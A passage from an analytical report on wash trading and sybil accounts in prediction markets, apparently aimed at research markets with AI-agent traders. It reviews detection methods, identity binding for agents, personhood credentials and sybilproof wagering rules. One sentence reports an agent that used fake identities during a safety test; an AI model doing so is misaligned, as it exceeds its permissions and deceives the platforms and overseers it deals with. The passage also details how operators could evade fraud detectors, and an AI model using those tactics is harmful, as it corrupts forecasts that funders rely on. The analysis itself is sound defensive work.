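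Sirolly and colleagues prove that the scores always converge, which took 12 updates on Polymarket. They also prove that the updates leave the volume-weighted average score unchanged, so the method shifts suspicion between wallets without adding to the total. The Polymarket average is 0.747, so a score near 0.75 is not unusually high.

### A cut-off for each market

The method flags a trade when both wallets score at or above a cut-off, which it sets separately for each market. With a good cut-off, the suspects should trade mostly with each other. The researchers measure this by "spillover", the share of the suspects' trading that involves an outsider. If suspects trade 950 shares among themselves and 50 with outsiders, the spillover is 5%.

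For each market, the method tries cut-offs between 0.8 and 0.99 and picks the one with the least spillover. It treats all spillover below 0.1% as equally good and picks the lowest cut-off if several tie. If no cut-off brings spillover down to 10%, it records no wash trading in that market.

The Pennsylvania market described earlier, in which two wallets passed a block of shares back and forth 90 times, shows how the two steps narrow the search. Of its 453 wallets, 32.5% started with a score of at least 0.9. After three updates, 13.7% still scored that high, but only five wallets had also traded with another high scorer in that market. The chosen cut-off was about 0.915, with a spillover of 2.2%. Three of the five were those two wallets and a third that helped them open and close their positions. Their trades made up 56.8% of the shares traded in the market.

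### Looking for closed loops

An older approach, which follows the legal definition of a wash trade more closely, looks for sets of trades that leave every trader's position unchanged. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (Victor and Weintraud, 2021) applied it to IDEX and EtherDelta, two early crypto exchanges with order books.

One method for detecting wash traders starts by drawing an arrow from seller to buyer for every trade in a token. It then finds groups of accounts in which the arrows lead from any member to any other, and keeps the groups that recur at least 100 times. Within each group, it takes all the trades in an hour and checks whether every account's purchases and sales cancel out, to within 1% of the average trade size. If they don't, it drops the last trade and checks again until the rest balance or only one trade is left. It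 repeats the search over windows of a day and a week.

Sirolly and colleagues ran a version of this method on Polymarket and compared it with their own, which flags 24.2% of all shares traded. Their method flags 80.5% of the volume that the older method flags, but the older method flags only 26.5% of the volume that theirs does. These figures imply that the older method flags about 8% of all shares traded.

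Searching for loops of trades works poorly on Polymarket because operators there often don't complete them. In a market on US job growth, for example, one operator bought 95 "no" shares from outsiders, passed them through 985 trades among 16 wallets, and sold them back to outsiders. A loop also breaks if a stranger intercepts one of the orders. Many wallets complete a loop only once, so Sirolly and colleagues dropped the requirement of 100 repeats to give the older method a better chance of finding them. But they searched only one-hour windows, whereas Victor and Weintraud also searched days and weeks, so 26.5% may understate what the older method could find.

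The difference is largest among groups of wallets that the researchers had identified by other means. The table shows how much of each group's internal trading the two methods flag.

| Group | Partner scores | Closed loops |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | 94.4% | 5.7% |
| Lander | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| TenChar | 90.9% | 0.1% |
| Carti | 86.1% | 18.6% |
| TwoTrade | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| monasa | 0.0% | 30.0% |

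### Why two groups escaped

The TwoTrade wallets traded in threes. A hub wallet and a second wallet took opposite sides of a new bet, the hub sold its shares to a third wallet, and the second and third then closed their positions against each other. The hub repeated this many times with new partners, each of which took part in only one triangle. Sometimes the triangle was never completed and a partner held its shares until settlement, which gave that partner a starting score of zero. This happened often enough to pull many of the group's final scores down to between 0.8 and 0.9, just below the method's cut-offs.

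A fixed cut-off of 0.8 would have caught 86.7% of rapid triangular trades across Polymarket, compared with 12.1% under the market-by-market cut-offs. But it would also have flagged about 40% of all shares ever traded on the platform, based on the figures Sirolly and colleagues report for each type of trade. Some of the extra volume would probably have been legitimate.

The monasa wallet kept at least 3,000 of its roughly 15,000 shares throughout its 280 rounds of washing. The researchers cite it as an example of how a wallet can avoid closing its positions. This may not be the whole explanation, because monasa sold its remaining shares over the next nine days, which should count as a closure by their definition. The market may also have lacked a cut-off with low enough spillover.

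### Checking without an answer key

The researchers had no list of the actual wash trades, so they could check the method only indirectly. They chose two of its main settings, the lowest permitted cut-off and the maximum spillover, partly because these gave reasonable results in markets where trading diagrams showed obviously abnormal clusters.

One check on the scores uses holding times and price changes, which the method ignores. Among wallets that closed at least one position, 44% of those scoring 0.9 or more typically held positions for under a minute, compared with 6% of those scoring below 0.8. More than 96% of the high scorers typically closed at a price less than a cent from where they had opened, compared with 35% of the low scorers. An operator trading with itself would be expected to trade quickly at a nearly unchanged price, but some professional traders also work this way.

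Direct payments between wallets are better evidence of common ownership. The researchers had used such payments to identify the linked sports network, and the method flags 99.9% of the trading within it. They found another network the same way, but the method flags only 56.0% of the trading among its 1,823 trading wallets. They assembled several of the other groups by starting with a few suspects and adding wallets that traded almost exclusively with them. High detection rates for those groups are less impressive because the method detects the same exclusive trading.

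All these checks test whether the method catches wash trades, and are little help in estimating how many honest trades it flags by mistake. The best evidence on that comes from before June 2024, when the method finds almost nothing, even with a fixed cut-off of 0.8. Polymarket already had plenty of honest traders who closed their positions, and if the method routinely mistook them for wash traders, it would have flagged them then too.

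### How an operator could adapt

Sirolly and colleagues warn that if an exchange adopted their method, wash traders would change their behaviour to avoid it. Under their definitions, this might cost little. In one market, a Fantasy wallet and its partner took opposite positions of 30,128 shares and then closed all but three. The method treats these positions as closed because the remainder is well below 0.5% of the peak. If each wallet had kept 151 shares, just over the threshold, neither position would have counted as closed. The operator would have had to leave 151 matching pairs open until settlement, when they would pay $151 whatever the result.

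Two wallets that have the same starting score and trade only with each other keep that score as their final score. To fall below 0.8, the lowest cut-off, they would need to leave positions open only in markets that account for just over a fifth of their volume.

The researchers suggest other starting scores that might be harder to evade, such as one based on how much money a wallet ties up, and for how long, relative to the volume it produces. They leave open whether any method would keep working once traders adjusted to it. Fan and colleagues used the original settings on trades up to September 2026, ten months after the first version of the method appeared, so operators could have read about it by then. Evasion could explain some of the gap between their figure and the earlier platform-wide figure, although the two studies also covered different markets.

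### When everyone has the same partner

Victor and Weintraud expected wash traders to move to exchanges with automated market makers, but left open how they would operate there. The earlier calculations showed that one account is enough to wash trade under the LMSR, so the record contains no second account and no group of colluders to find.

Partner scores can't help either. Suppose an analyst treats the market maker as one more account, with a final score of m. It is every trader's only partner, so a trader with starting score x0 ends at

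½(x0 + m)

Every trader gets the same ½m, so the ranking is the same as it was at the start. An honest agent that changed its mind and sold its shares gets the same score as an operator that washed the same volume.

The cut-off doesn't fix the method. Suppose traders who always close produce half the volume and traders who never close produce the rest. If the market maker's starting score is 0, m is 1/6, the closers end at 0.58, and the method flags nobody. If the analyst sets that starting score to 1, m is 5/6 and the closers end at 0.92. The method still flags nobody, because half of the market maker's volume is with traders who hold, which makes the spillover 50%. With a starting score of 1, the method flags trades only when closers produce at least 90% of the volume, and then it flags all of the closers' trades, honest or not.

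In one Polymarket market, Sirolly and colleagues found 3,866 apparent sybil wallets that bought shares at 99.6 cents and sold them at 99.5 cents. They traded with 12 wallets that looked like legitimate professional dealers, and these trades made up 4.6% of the market's volume. The method generally doesn't flag such trades, because the dealers also trade with the public. Under an automated market maker, all trades would have this problem, because every account trades with the market maker.

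### Round trips by one account

A platform with an automated market maker can still look at each account separately. *ZAPs* (SP, S and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for distributing crypto rewards that gives no credit for a position opened and closed within the same block, the batch in which a blockchain records transactions. Three of the four authors are officers of or advisers to Zeru Finance, which deploys the system. A research market without a blockchain could ignore positions opened and closed within a few seconds.

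An operator can get around such a rule by waiting. If a market has eight trades a day, arriving independently at a steady rate, there is about a 72% chance that nobody else trades in a given hour. An operator that holds one share for an hour before selling it risks very little, as calculated earlier, and can repeat this cycle on thirty questions at once.

A measure of how long money stays at risk is harder to beat. It follows the alternative starting score that Sirolly and colleagues propose, and it doesn't depend on trading partners. In the anagram market, an honest trader who pays 28.1 credits for 50 yes shares and holds them for two weeks ties up 7.9 credit-days per share traded. An operator that buys 138.6 shares for 91.6 credits and sells them a minute later ties up about 0.0002 credit-days per share traded.

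A sponsor could ignore volume from accounts below, say, 1 credit-day per share, but an honest program that trades quickly would also fall below that threshold. An operator with free credits could raise its average by leaving them idle. If it kept most of a 100-credit endowment in matching yes and no shares for two weeks, it would build up nearly 1,400 credit-days, enough to meet the threshold for almost 1,400 shares of volume. The earlier example produced 27,700 shares with fewer credits, so the threshold would limit wash trading without identifying who does it.

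### Following the money

Sybil accounts need funding, and a shared source of funds can connect accounts that never trade with each other. The linked sports network on Polymarket began with a wallet that sent about $5,000 to each of six others in under four hours. Sirolly and colleagues could trace the money forward from that wallet to the rest of the network, but back only as far as two crypto exchanges, Bybit and OKX. An exchange pools its customers' money, so a payment from it doesn't reveal which customer sent it.

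Payments can also reveal links that don't appear in the trade records. In *Beyond the Surface*, Tošić, Hrovatin and Vičič (2023) studied seven collections of digital artworks and connected their past owners through the full history of ordinary payments on the Ethereum blockchain. They treated two owners as linked if a short enough chain of payments ran from one to the other, with shorter chains counting as stronger links. They first removed more than 800 addresses belonging to exchanges and mining pools, which would have connected strangers. They conclude that wash trading was much more widespread than earlier studies had found, at up to 25% of volume in six of the collections and 93% in the other.

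Tošić and colleagues assume that accounts that pay each other directly belong either to the same person or to people who trust each other. Such payments are reasonable grounds to investigate but weak proof of common ownership, since people also pay friends, employees and suppliers. The assumption gets weaker as the chain of payments gets longer, and they limit its length partly because too many accounts would otherwise be linked.

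The reward system in *ZAPs* uses a simpler rule, grouping wallets by the address that first sent them money. In a test on 500 wallets, SP and colleagues removed 39 addresses that funded many wallets and appeared to be exchanges or similar services. This left 32 groups containing 97 wallets, and 17 of the groups were pairs. One pair had received about $191 million and sent out about the same amount, which the researchers think looks more like part of an exchange than a reward-farming operation. The system therefore also checks whether the wallets in a group behave alike and whether their funder passes further tests.

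Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghosts of Polymarket*, traced the funding of wallets used to deliberately make agreed trades on Polymarket fail. One funder had supplied 24,539 new wallets in five days, which is easy to spot. Most trails, however, ended at exchanges. In a minority of cases, the operators had laundered the money. Some used a central wallet that sent each disposable wallet just enough to pay one transaction fee, collected the change afterwards and passed the remainder to a new central wallet. Others used a mixer, a service that combines many people's money to obscure where it came from.

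A research market that hands out free credits can't link accounts by their first funder, because that is always the sponsor. Withdrawals may be more useful. An operator that moves free credits between accounts eventually has to withdraw the winnings, and several accounts paying out to one bank account or wallet are good evidence of a single operator. But the sponsor sees this only when someone withdraws, perhaps months after a research funder has acted on the market price. If the agents are competing for reputation or laboratory time and never withdraw money, the sponsor may never find out.

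### Creation times and repeated reversals

Accounts made by a program often appear in bursts. The 1,811 wallets that traded with monasa in two German election markets were all created within 18 minutes on 23 December 2024. Sirolly and colleagues suggest using the average gap between a wallet's creation time and those of its partners as another starting score. Under an automated market maker, accounts don't trade with each other, so the platform would have to compare creation times across all accounts, or across those that trade on the same questions.

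A burst of sign-ups is weaker evidence of sybil accounts in a research market. If a sponsor opens registration on an announced date, dozens of honest agents may sign up within the first hour. An operator who knows that bursts are being checked can also avoid causing one by creating one account a day.

Trades can also suggest that one operator controls two accounts. When account A moves the price and account B moves it back, they have in effect bet against each other, although the record contains only trades with the program. A platform could look for pairs in which one account repeatedly moves the price and the other repeatedly reverses the move at a profit. Both the transfer of free credit and the two-account bluff can leave this pattern.

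An honest trader that is good at spotting mistakes will also profit repeatedly from a bad trader. The platform should therefore compare how B responds to A's trades with how B responds to everyone else's. If B makes 90% of the corrections to A's trades but only 2% of the corrections to other traders', it probably knows something about A. The platform could also check whether B reacts faster to A than to others. These tests are suggestions based on how the LMSR works, and nobody appears to have tried them on a research market.

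An operator can make its reversals too small to notice. In the free-credit example, the two accounts bought one share at a time and barely moved the price. The platform would have to look instead at their final holdings of 200 yes shares and 200 no shares. Two honest agents could disagree like this on one question, but they would be unlikely to end up with equal and opposite holdings on twenty. The operator could respond by splitting the 200 no shares among three accounts holding 90, 70 and 40.

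### False alarms in small markets

Honest traders are more likely to look like colluders when there are few of them, because they keep meeting the same partners. Victor and Weintraud suggest that accounts with far more trades than partners may be suspicious. On IDEX and EtherDelta, the median account made one trade per partner, and the 99th percentile was 3.25. But if three agents shared an order book, any agent that made eight trades would average at least four per partner. Victor and Weintraud also warn that limiting trades between the same two accounts could block legitimate trading in a small market.

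Partner scores have the same problem. Sirolly and colleagues reduce false alarms by scoring each wallet on all its markets, but on a research platform with three agents, honest traders may trade with the same partners in every market. Suppose two honest agents regularly buy and sell as they revise their opinions, while the third trades rarely and holds its shares. If each active agent does 95% of its trading with the other, both score about 0.98, the spillover is 9.5%, and the method flags all the trading between them.

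Reversals are also weak evidence when few agents could have made them. Suppose account A makes five mistakes, and each of the other two agents is equally likely to correct each one. The chance that the same agent corrects all five is one in 16. With 64 other traders, all equally likely to respond, the chance that the same agent corrects even the first three is one in 4,096. In practice, the chances aren't equal. If agents trade in a fixed order, the same agent always gets the first opportunity to correct A.

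More accounts make each coincidence less likely, but give the platform more pairs to test. The average human replication market had 65 traders, who form 2,080 pairs. Suppose one pair has a common operator, and a test flags such pairs 90% of the time and innocent pairs 1% of the time. The test will flag about 21 innocent pairs and probably the guilty one. The platform could reduce these errors by waiting for a pattern to recur across many questions, but with only thirty questions, it may not see enough trades before the funder needs an answer.

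Honest agents built on the same language model can trade much like one operator's accounts. SP and colleagues treat similar behaviour among wallets with a common funder as a strong sign of a sybil operation, but agents in ten independent laboratories could also fit that description if they used the same model and one university paid for them all.

A detector can mistake honest accounts for suspicious ones if fake accounts are common enough in its training data. SP and colleagues tested a program that flags unusual wallets, using wallets linked to exploits and phishing as the malicious examples. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen malicious wallet as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one, where guessing would score 50%. When they trained it on both kinds of wallet, it scored 25%. The malicious wallets outnumbered the benign ones and so defined what was normal, which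 made busy honest wallets look unusual. Training it on benign wallets alone raised the score to 63.8%, but a new research market might not have a reliable set of honest agents to train on.

In the same study's simulations, the system's defences changed the rewards of four kinds of legitimate user by between +1% and −8%, which gives some idea of how much its mistakes affect honest users. The defences cut the rewards of two simple types of bot by about 90%, but cut the rewards of an operator with many coordinated wallets by only 30%, because each wallet looked like a modest honest user. The researchers designed both the system and the simulated users, so real honest users may fare worse.

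The figures from actual use are less reassuring. The system considered 44% of the wallets in one reference group suspicious but didn't penalise them, and these wallets held 84% of all the rewards. SP and colleagues argue that many were professional or very active users whose regular habits resembled a bot's. Halving their rewards, as the system does for the next tier of suspects, would have cut total rewards by about 42%. That tier contained another 24% of wallets, and the study doesn't report how many were honest.

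A funder can use uncertain evidence without punishing anyone. Fan and colleagues, for example, remove flagged trades before they read a price and leave the accounts alone. Under the LMSR, a funder can also calculate what the price would be without a suspected group's shares. If the anagram market stands at 0.80 and the group holds 138.6 more yes shares than no shares, removing them gives a price of 0.50. Other traders might have acted differently if the group had never traded, so 0.50 isn't necessarily the right estimate. But a funder who would pay for the replication at 0.80 and not at 0.50 knows that the decision depends on whether those accounts are genuine.

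## Tying accounts to the operators behind them

A platform that knew who controlled each account wouldn't have to guess from trades and payments which accounts share an operator. It could give each operator one endowment, count all of an operator's accounts as one, and permanently ban operators that cheat. To do so, it has to establish that two accounts belong to different operators, which is difficult when anyone can register over the internet.

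### Why an open market can't count its traders

Douceur analysed a network whose members know one another only through the messages they send. A member that wants to know whether two others are distinct can ask a trusted agency, test them itself, or rely on members it has already accepted to vouch for them. He proved that the last two methods fail under realistic conditions.

The only direct test of whether accounts have different operators is a task that one operator couldn't do alone. For example, a research platform could send every new account a puzzle that takes a minute of computing time to solve and almost none to check. But a laboratory with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest trader can solve a hundred puzzles at once and open a hundred accounts. The platform can't make the puzzles harder without excluding the weakest honest traders.

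If accounts can join at different times, even that limit disappears, because the laboratory can use the same computers to solve one puzzle after another. Storage is a partial exception, because the platform could make each account keep a large file of random data and ask for samples from time to time. But this test would only be effective if the file filled most of an honest trader's disk.

Vouching makes the problem worse, because if three existing accounts can admit a newcomer, an operator with three accounts can admit as many more as it likes. Even an attacker that can pass only one test at a time can get several identities admitted if members don't coordinate their tests. Suppose 60 honest members test newcomers at different times, and any three of them can admit one. The attacker can present a new identity to a different three each time and end up with 20 identities.

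*The Sybil Attack* prompted a search for ways around these results. *On the establishment of distinct identities in overlay networks* describes a way to test whether identities are distinct without a central authority, using certificates that establish their locations. But location is weak evidence of who owns an AI agent, because independent laboratories may rent computers in the same data centre and one operator can rent computers in many data centres.

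### What an authority or a charge changes

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that only trusted certification could eliminate sybil attacks completely. The certifier has to ensure that each party receives exactly one certificate. Douceur offers no way to do this, and the survey concludes that it takes a manual or in-person process, which may be slow and expensive. The certifier also has to find and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

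Many systems implicitly rely on an authority to certify identities. The 2023 replication markets recruited people through email addresses on university websites, so the universities were in effect certifying the participants. Douceur warns that changing such a mechanism for unrelated reasons can remove the protection. His example is a file-storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, at a time when engineers were proposing a privacy feature that would undo much of the central control over those addresses. Similarly, a university that began giving email accounts to software agents could weaken a research market's protection against sybil accounts.

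Charging a fee for each account requires no certifier. If each new account receives 100 credits, a fee of the same value would remove the profit from moving free credit between accounts, since each extra account adds at most 100 credits to what the operator can withdraw. But honest newcomers would then have to pay for their starting credit. A smaller fee would make the fraud more expensive but still possible. At $5 an account, an operator could add 99 apparent supporters for $495, which might be worth paying if they won laboratory time for its hypothesis.

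Making a deposit returnable reduces the burden on honest and dishonest traders alike. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up 100 credits for a year costs 5 credits. The deposit becomes a serious deterrent only if the platform keeps it after catching a sybil account. If each fake account earns 50 credits and the platform catches one in ten, the deposit must exceed 500 credits to make cheating unprofitable. If the platform also wrongly accuses one in a hundred honest traders, a deposit of that size costs honest traders an average of 5 credits each, plus the interest.

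Both charges have the weakness that Douceur found in computing puzzles. If a charge is low enough for a doctoral student to pay once, a well-funded laboratory can pay it many times.

### What to bind an account to

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define identity binding as authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which leads to a driver through a registry. AI agents aren't legal entities, so the identity has to belong to a person or an organisation.

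A platform could also link an account to the company that hosts the agent, to the underlying model, or to the running instance, which is roughly one chat session with its own user and history. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that unique identifiers could connect an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. A platform that recorded all of these would still have to decide which to use when counting separate participants.

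Suppose one laboratory enters 50 agents that all run one model through one hosting company. Nineteen other laboratories each enter one agent running that model, ten through that host and nine through another.

| What the platform counts | First laboratory | All twenty laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Running instances | 50 | 69 |
| Legal persons responsible | 1 | 20 |
| Hosting companies | 1 | 2 |
| Models | 1 | 1 |

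Endowments and bans are best tied to the legal person responsible for an account. Giving each instance its own endowment would not stop sybil accounts, because a user can create another instance by opening a new chat. Giving one endowment per host would make eleven unrelated laboratories share a single endowment, and giving one per model would make all twenty laboratories share it.

Under that choice, the laboratory counts as one trader only if it takes responsibility for its agents itself. If the platform let individual employees take responsibility instead, 50 of them could register one agent each, and the laboratory would count as 50 traders again. An operator can also set up several companies, so the platform would have to find out who ultimately controls each one.

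Even a complete register of owners wouldn't show whether their agents make the same mistakes. The twenty laboratories are separate, but if their agents' errors had an average correlation of 0.3, their combined forecasts would carry about as much information as those of three independent forecasters. To judge how much weight to give the agents' agreement, a funder needs to know which models they run on as well as who operates them.

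### IDs issued by the host

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose that hosting companies create an ID for each instance of an AI system when a user starts a session. The ID would identify the system and the instance, and include information such as the system's documentation, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. The host could then digitally sign the ID and send it with each request the agent makes to an outside service, so a research market would receive it with every order.

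The market would need to check that the named host issued the ID, that nobody altered it in transit, and that it belongs to the agent placing the order. Existing technology can help with all three checks. But these checks don't prove that the information attached to the ID is accurate, so the market still has to trust the host.

The links between instances would expose an agent that created 50 sub-agents to trade for it. But an operator could avoid creating those links by opening 50 sessions by hand. The basic ID that Chan and colleagues suggest doesn't name the user, so the sessions would appear to belong to 50 unrelated users. Chan and colleagues consider user identification appropriate mainly in high-stakes settings. They leave to future work the case of an operator that runs a model on its own computers, with no host to issue IDs.

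The identifier would help a funder see which agents share a model, although fine-tuning complicates this. Chan and colleagues suggest giving a fine-tuned system a new identifier that links to the original. A platform that ignored the links would count 50 slightly altered copies of one model as 50 models.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds certificates from auditors and others that could cover an agent's tools or how closely people supervise it. It also warns that certifiers can fail. TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them at all, and one study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than sites it hadn't certified.

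### Delegation by a user

An agent also needs a way to prove that somebody authorised it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose adding one to OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people log in to one service through an account with another.

The user logs in to an identity provider and receives an ID token, a signed digital record of who they are. They then register the agent with the provider, which gives the agent its own token. Finally, the user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires. Before accepting an order, a market would check the tokens with the provider.

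The agent's authorisation would show that a particular user had allowed it to spend, say, up to 100 credits, but not whether that user had other accounts. South and colleagues allow the underlying identity to be as weak as an email account, so an operator with 50 email accounts could properly authorise 50 agents. Protection against sybil accounts therefore depends on how carefully the identity provider checks its users.

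South and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials, which rely less on one central provider. An issuer such as a university signs a set of claims, and the holder shows each service only the claims it needs. This makes it harder for the provider to track people across services, but developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already supports, such as cancelling a token.

### Credentials for one person each

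*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) addresses duplicate identities. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't already received a credential from it. The person can store the credential on their own device and, when they join a service, use a cryptographic proof to show that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. If they try to join again, the service can detect that they have already used their credential there, but it doesn't know who they are. Even if the service and the issuer compare records, they can't trace the person's activity.

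The market has to trust the issuer to give each person only one credential. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers so that no single one becomes too powerful, but a market that accepted three of them might admit the same person three times. If each account started with 100 free credits, that person could move credit between the three accounts and eventually withdraw 200, which is a much smaller problem than unlimited accounts.

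An AI system can't obtain a personhood credential, since the credential's purpose is to distinguish people from AI. South and colleagues suggest that a person use the credential to prove they are real and then delegate authority to an agent. A market could then link all the agents that one person had authorised. But a laboratory with 50 employees has access to 50 credentials, which would not show that their holders share an employer.

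### Payment protocols for agents

*Provable Authority* (2026) describes three of the standards that companies have begun to publish for agents that buy things. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to a specific transaction, and returns a receipt. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, standardises checkout, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. A shop needs to know that an order is genuine, but has little reason to care whether 50 orders come from one customer. None of these functions would show a research market that two agents have different owners.

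*Provable Authority* proposes a protocol that is closer to what a market needs. Before a transaction goes ahead, the system checks the agent's permission against the organisation's records and sets aside part of its spending limit. If a laboratory's agents shared a limit of 100 credits, 50 of them placing orders at once couldn't spend 100 each. This would work only for agents the laboratory had registered as its own.

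Ordinary identity checks are much more established. Banks must verify their customers, and companies such as Uber and DoorDash verify their drivers. Adler and colleagues also cite British Columbia's Person Credential as a particularly relevant example of the kind of system they propose. No research market is known to use any of these systems to limit how many AI agents an operator can enter.

### Identity checks on Polymarket

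Polymarket has tightened its controls since researchers measured the wash trading described earlier. In April 2026 it announced an agreement with Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company, which it said would help it monitor trading on its international platform and enforce its rules. According to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Adds New Detection Tools After Insider Bet Backlash* (2026), the tools include a model for detecting signs of insider knowledge, and others that produce evidence for regulators and law enforcement. Tools that use blockchain records can connect wallets, for instance through their funding, but they can't stop someone from opening a second wallet.

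The platform is also reportedly expanding its identity checks. According to Biometric Update's *Polymarket's VPN crackdown puts prediction market ID controls under scrutiny*, active traders may have to pass them, and people who use a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location may lose their accounts. Polymarket's US arm reportedly requires full checks of everyone. Much of the pressure for these measures comes from concern about insider trading and access from prohibited countries. Nobody appears to have measured whether the measures have reduced wash trading.

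Two articles from September 2026, both based on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, suggest that the checks on US users had serious problems. *WSJ: Polymarket Dropped a Laundering Control* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a payment processor was rejecting more than 80% of Polymarket's US deposits as fraudulent in February. The company's compliance chief wrote up the problem and later resigned. The processor was stopping many suspect payments, but many people with suspect payment details had still got as far as trying to deposit money.

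The other failure involved duplicate accounts. In *Polymarket Bug Reportedly Let Identity Thieves Into Existing Accounts*, Torpey (2026) reports that fraudsters tried in late July to open accounts with the stolen personal details of existing users. The site let them into those users' accounts, with access to linked cards and bank accounts. This affected nearly 500 people. The site had apparently recognised that the person described already had an account, but it accepted the stolen details as proof that the applicant was that person. A research market that allowed one account per person would need to check separately whether the person described already had an account and whether the applicant was that person.

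Photographs are also becoming weaker proof of identity. Adler and colleagues warn that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a matching driver's licence, and that fraudsters can buy genuine photos of people holding their passports.

### Willing partners and rented identities

Accurate identity checks don't stop verified people from cooperating. Two colleagues can still place opposite bets with their free credit and split the profit. The platform can ban such agreements, but it then has to prove that one existed.

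An operator can also pay people to lend their identities, which only requires them to pass an identity check and hand over their accounts. Suppose it rents 99 accounts for 50 credits each and uses them alongside its own. Over enough questions, the 100 accounts produce 9,900 credits of withdrawable profit. The operator pays 4,950 in rent and keeps the other 4,950.

*IDs for AI Systems* acknowledges that people could lend their IDs, but suggests they might hesitate because a borrower could damage their reputation. Personhood credentials weaken that deterrent because each pseudonym works on only one service, so a ban there doesn't follow the lender to others. Adler and colleagues therefore want credentials to expire or require regular re-authentication. This makes lending less convenient, but a lender can repeat the check and charge more.

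Tying accounts to verified people still makes punishment more effective, because a platform can ban a person permanently, while an operator can replace an anonymous account within minutes. A ban is a serious loss for a laboratory that hopes to compete for prizes every year, but almost no loss for someone who never intended to trade.

Agents may also create identities that their operators didn't ask for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an agent that used fake identities during a test. If a platform held operators responsible for every account their agents opened, operators would have a reason to supervise those agents.

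### The cost to anonymity

Some researchers have good reasons not to trade under their own names. A doctoral student who expects a supervisor's finding to fail may be unwilling to bet against it in public. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that reduced anonymity can threaten people's safety, discourage whistleblowing and make them less willing to express new ideas. If these researchers stay away, the market loses some of the information its sponsor is paying for.

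A market can tie accounts to people without publishing their names. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the names and disclose them only when necessary. In a research market, a group of universities might act as the intermediary, and could tell the platform that two accounts share an operator without naming the operator. Operators would have to trust the intermediary to keep their records safe. Torpey notes that criminals recently offered 153 million driver's licences for sale after a breach at an identity verification company.

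A personhood credential would protect the student better, because nobody would hold a record connecting their name to their trades. It would also let the market limit each person to one account per issuer. But a trader's behavior can still identify them. If only three people know the result of an unpublished pilot study, a large sale just after the study ends will point to them. Paying winnings into a bank account would also attach a name to the pseudonym.

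The platform also has to decide how long a pseudonym should last. If traders keep the same one for every question, the platform can look for accounts that repeatedly reverse each other's trades, but observers have more chances to identify the traders. A new pseudonym for each question would give traders more privacy but would hide those patterns.

A credential that proves only that its holder is a unique person can't show whether they work for the laboratory running the replication, or whether 49 other traders have the same employer. Adler and colleagues allow people to combine it with other credentials. A university could, for example, certify that a trader belongs to a particular laboratory without giving the trader's name. The market could then count laboratories instead of people, but certifying that a trader belongs to a laboratory with only three members comes close to naming them.

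## Market rules that give extra accounts nothing

Identity checks fail when verified people lend out their accounts, and some research markets will have no checks. A platform can instead choose rules under which extra accounts earn their operator nothing, so it doesn't need to know who controls them. No single rule does this for volume, agreement and subsidies at once, and most available rules also leave honest traders worse off in some way.

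### What sybilproofness requires

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, give a formal definition. They consider betting systems in which each account stakes some money and reports a forecast. Take any group of accounts that make the same report, and let them redistribute their combined stake however they like, including by merging accounts or opening new ones. The system is sybilproof if, whatever the outcome,

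- the group's total payout stays the same, and
- the payout to every account outside the group stays the same.

The second condition means that an operator can't hurt its rivals by splitting up.

The definition of a sybilproof rule holds the group's total stake fixed. Free starting credit breaks that assumption, because every new account adds to the operator's stake. A sybilproof rule therefore doesn't stop an operator from moving starting credit between accounts.

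### Weighted-score wagering

Lambert and colleagues' own system satisfies this definition. Every account submits a stake and a forecast before the outcome is known, and a scoring rule then gives each forecast r a score between 0 and 1. For a yes/no question the score can be

s = 1 − (ω − r)²

where ω is 1 if the finding replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Cummings, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, write the profit of an account with stake m as

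profit = m (s − S)

where S is the average of all the scores, weighted by stake. Accounts that beat the average take money from those that fall short of it.

Suppose an operator and two other traders bet on the anagram study. The average score is 0.756 if the finding replicates and 0.636 if it doesn't.

| Account | Stake | Forecast | Profit if it replicates | Profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
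| Operator | 40 | 0.80 | +8.16 | −11.04 |
| Second trader | 40 | 0.50 | −0.24 | +4.56 |
| Third trader | 20 | 0.20 | −7.92 | +6.48 |

Suppose the operator now splits its stake into accounts of 30 and 10, both forecasting 0.80. If the finding replicates, they earn 6.12 and 2.04, which again totals 8.16. If it doesn't, they lose 8.28 and 2.76, a total of 11.04. The average depends only on how much money is staked on each forecast, so it doesn't change, and the other two traders earn the same as before.

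Making different reports from the two accounts doesn't help either. Lambert and colleagues show that a group maximises its expected total payout only when every member reports honestly. They also prove that, among betting systems with smooth payouts, only weighted-score rules are sybilproof, break even, treat all accounts alike, reward honest forecasts, and ensure that a trader who improves its own expected payout never improves anyone else's.

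Each account bets once and can't sell, so an operator can't produce volume with round trips here, but it can still fake a large total stake. Suppose honest traders have staked 100 credits on a correct forecast of 0.50, and the operator stakes 900 on 0.80. The operator is betting mostly against itself, so it expects to lose only 8.1 credits and can't lose more than 35.1. A funder who averaged the forecasts by stake would get 0.77. Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.77 under the LMSR with b = 100 would cost the operator an expected 17.2 credits. The operator could also spread the 900 credits over ninety accounts at no extra cost, so the rule doesn't stop it from inflating a count of traders.

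### What wagering gives up

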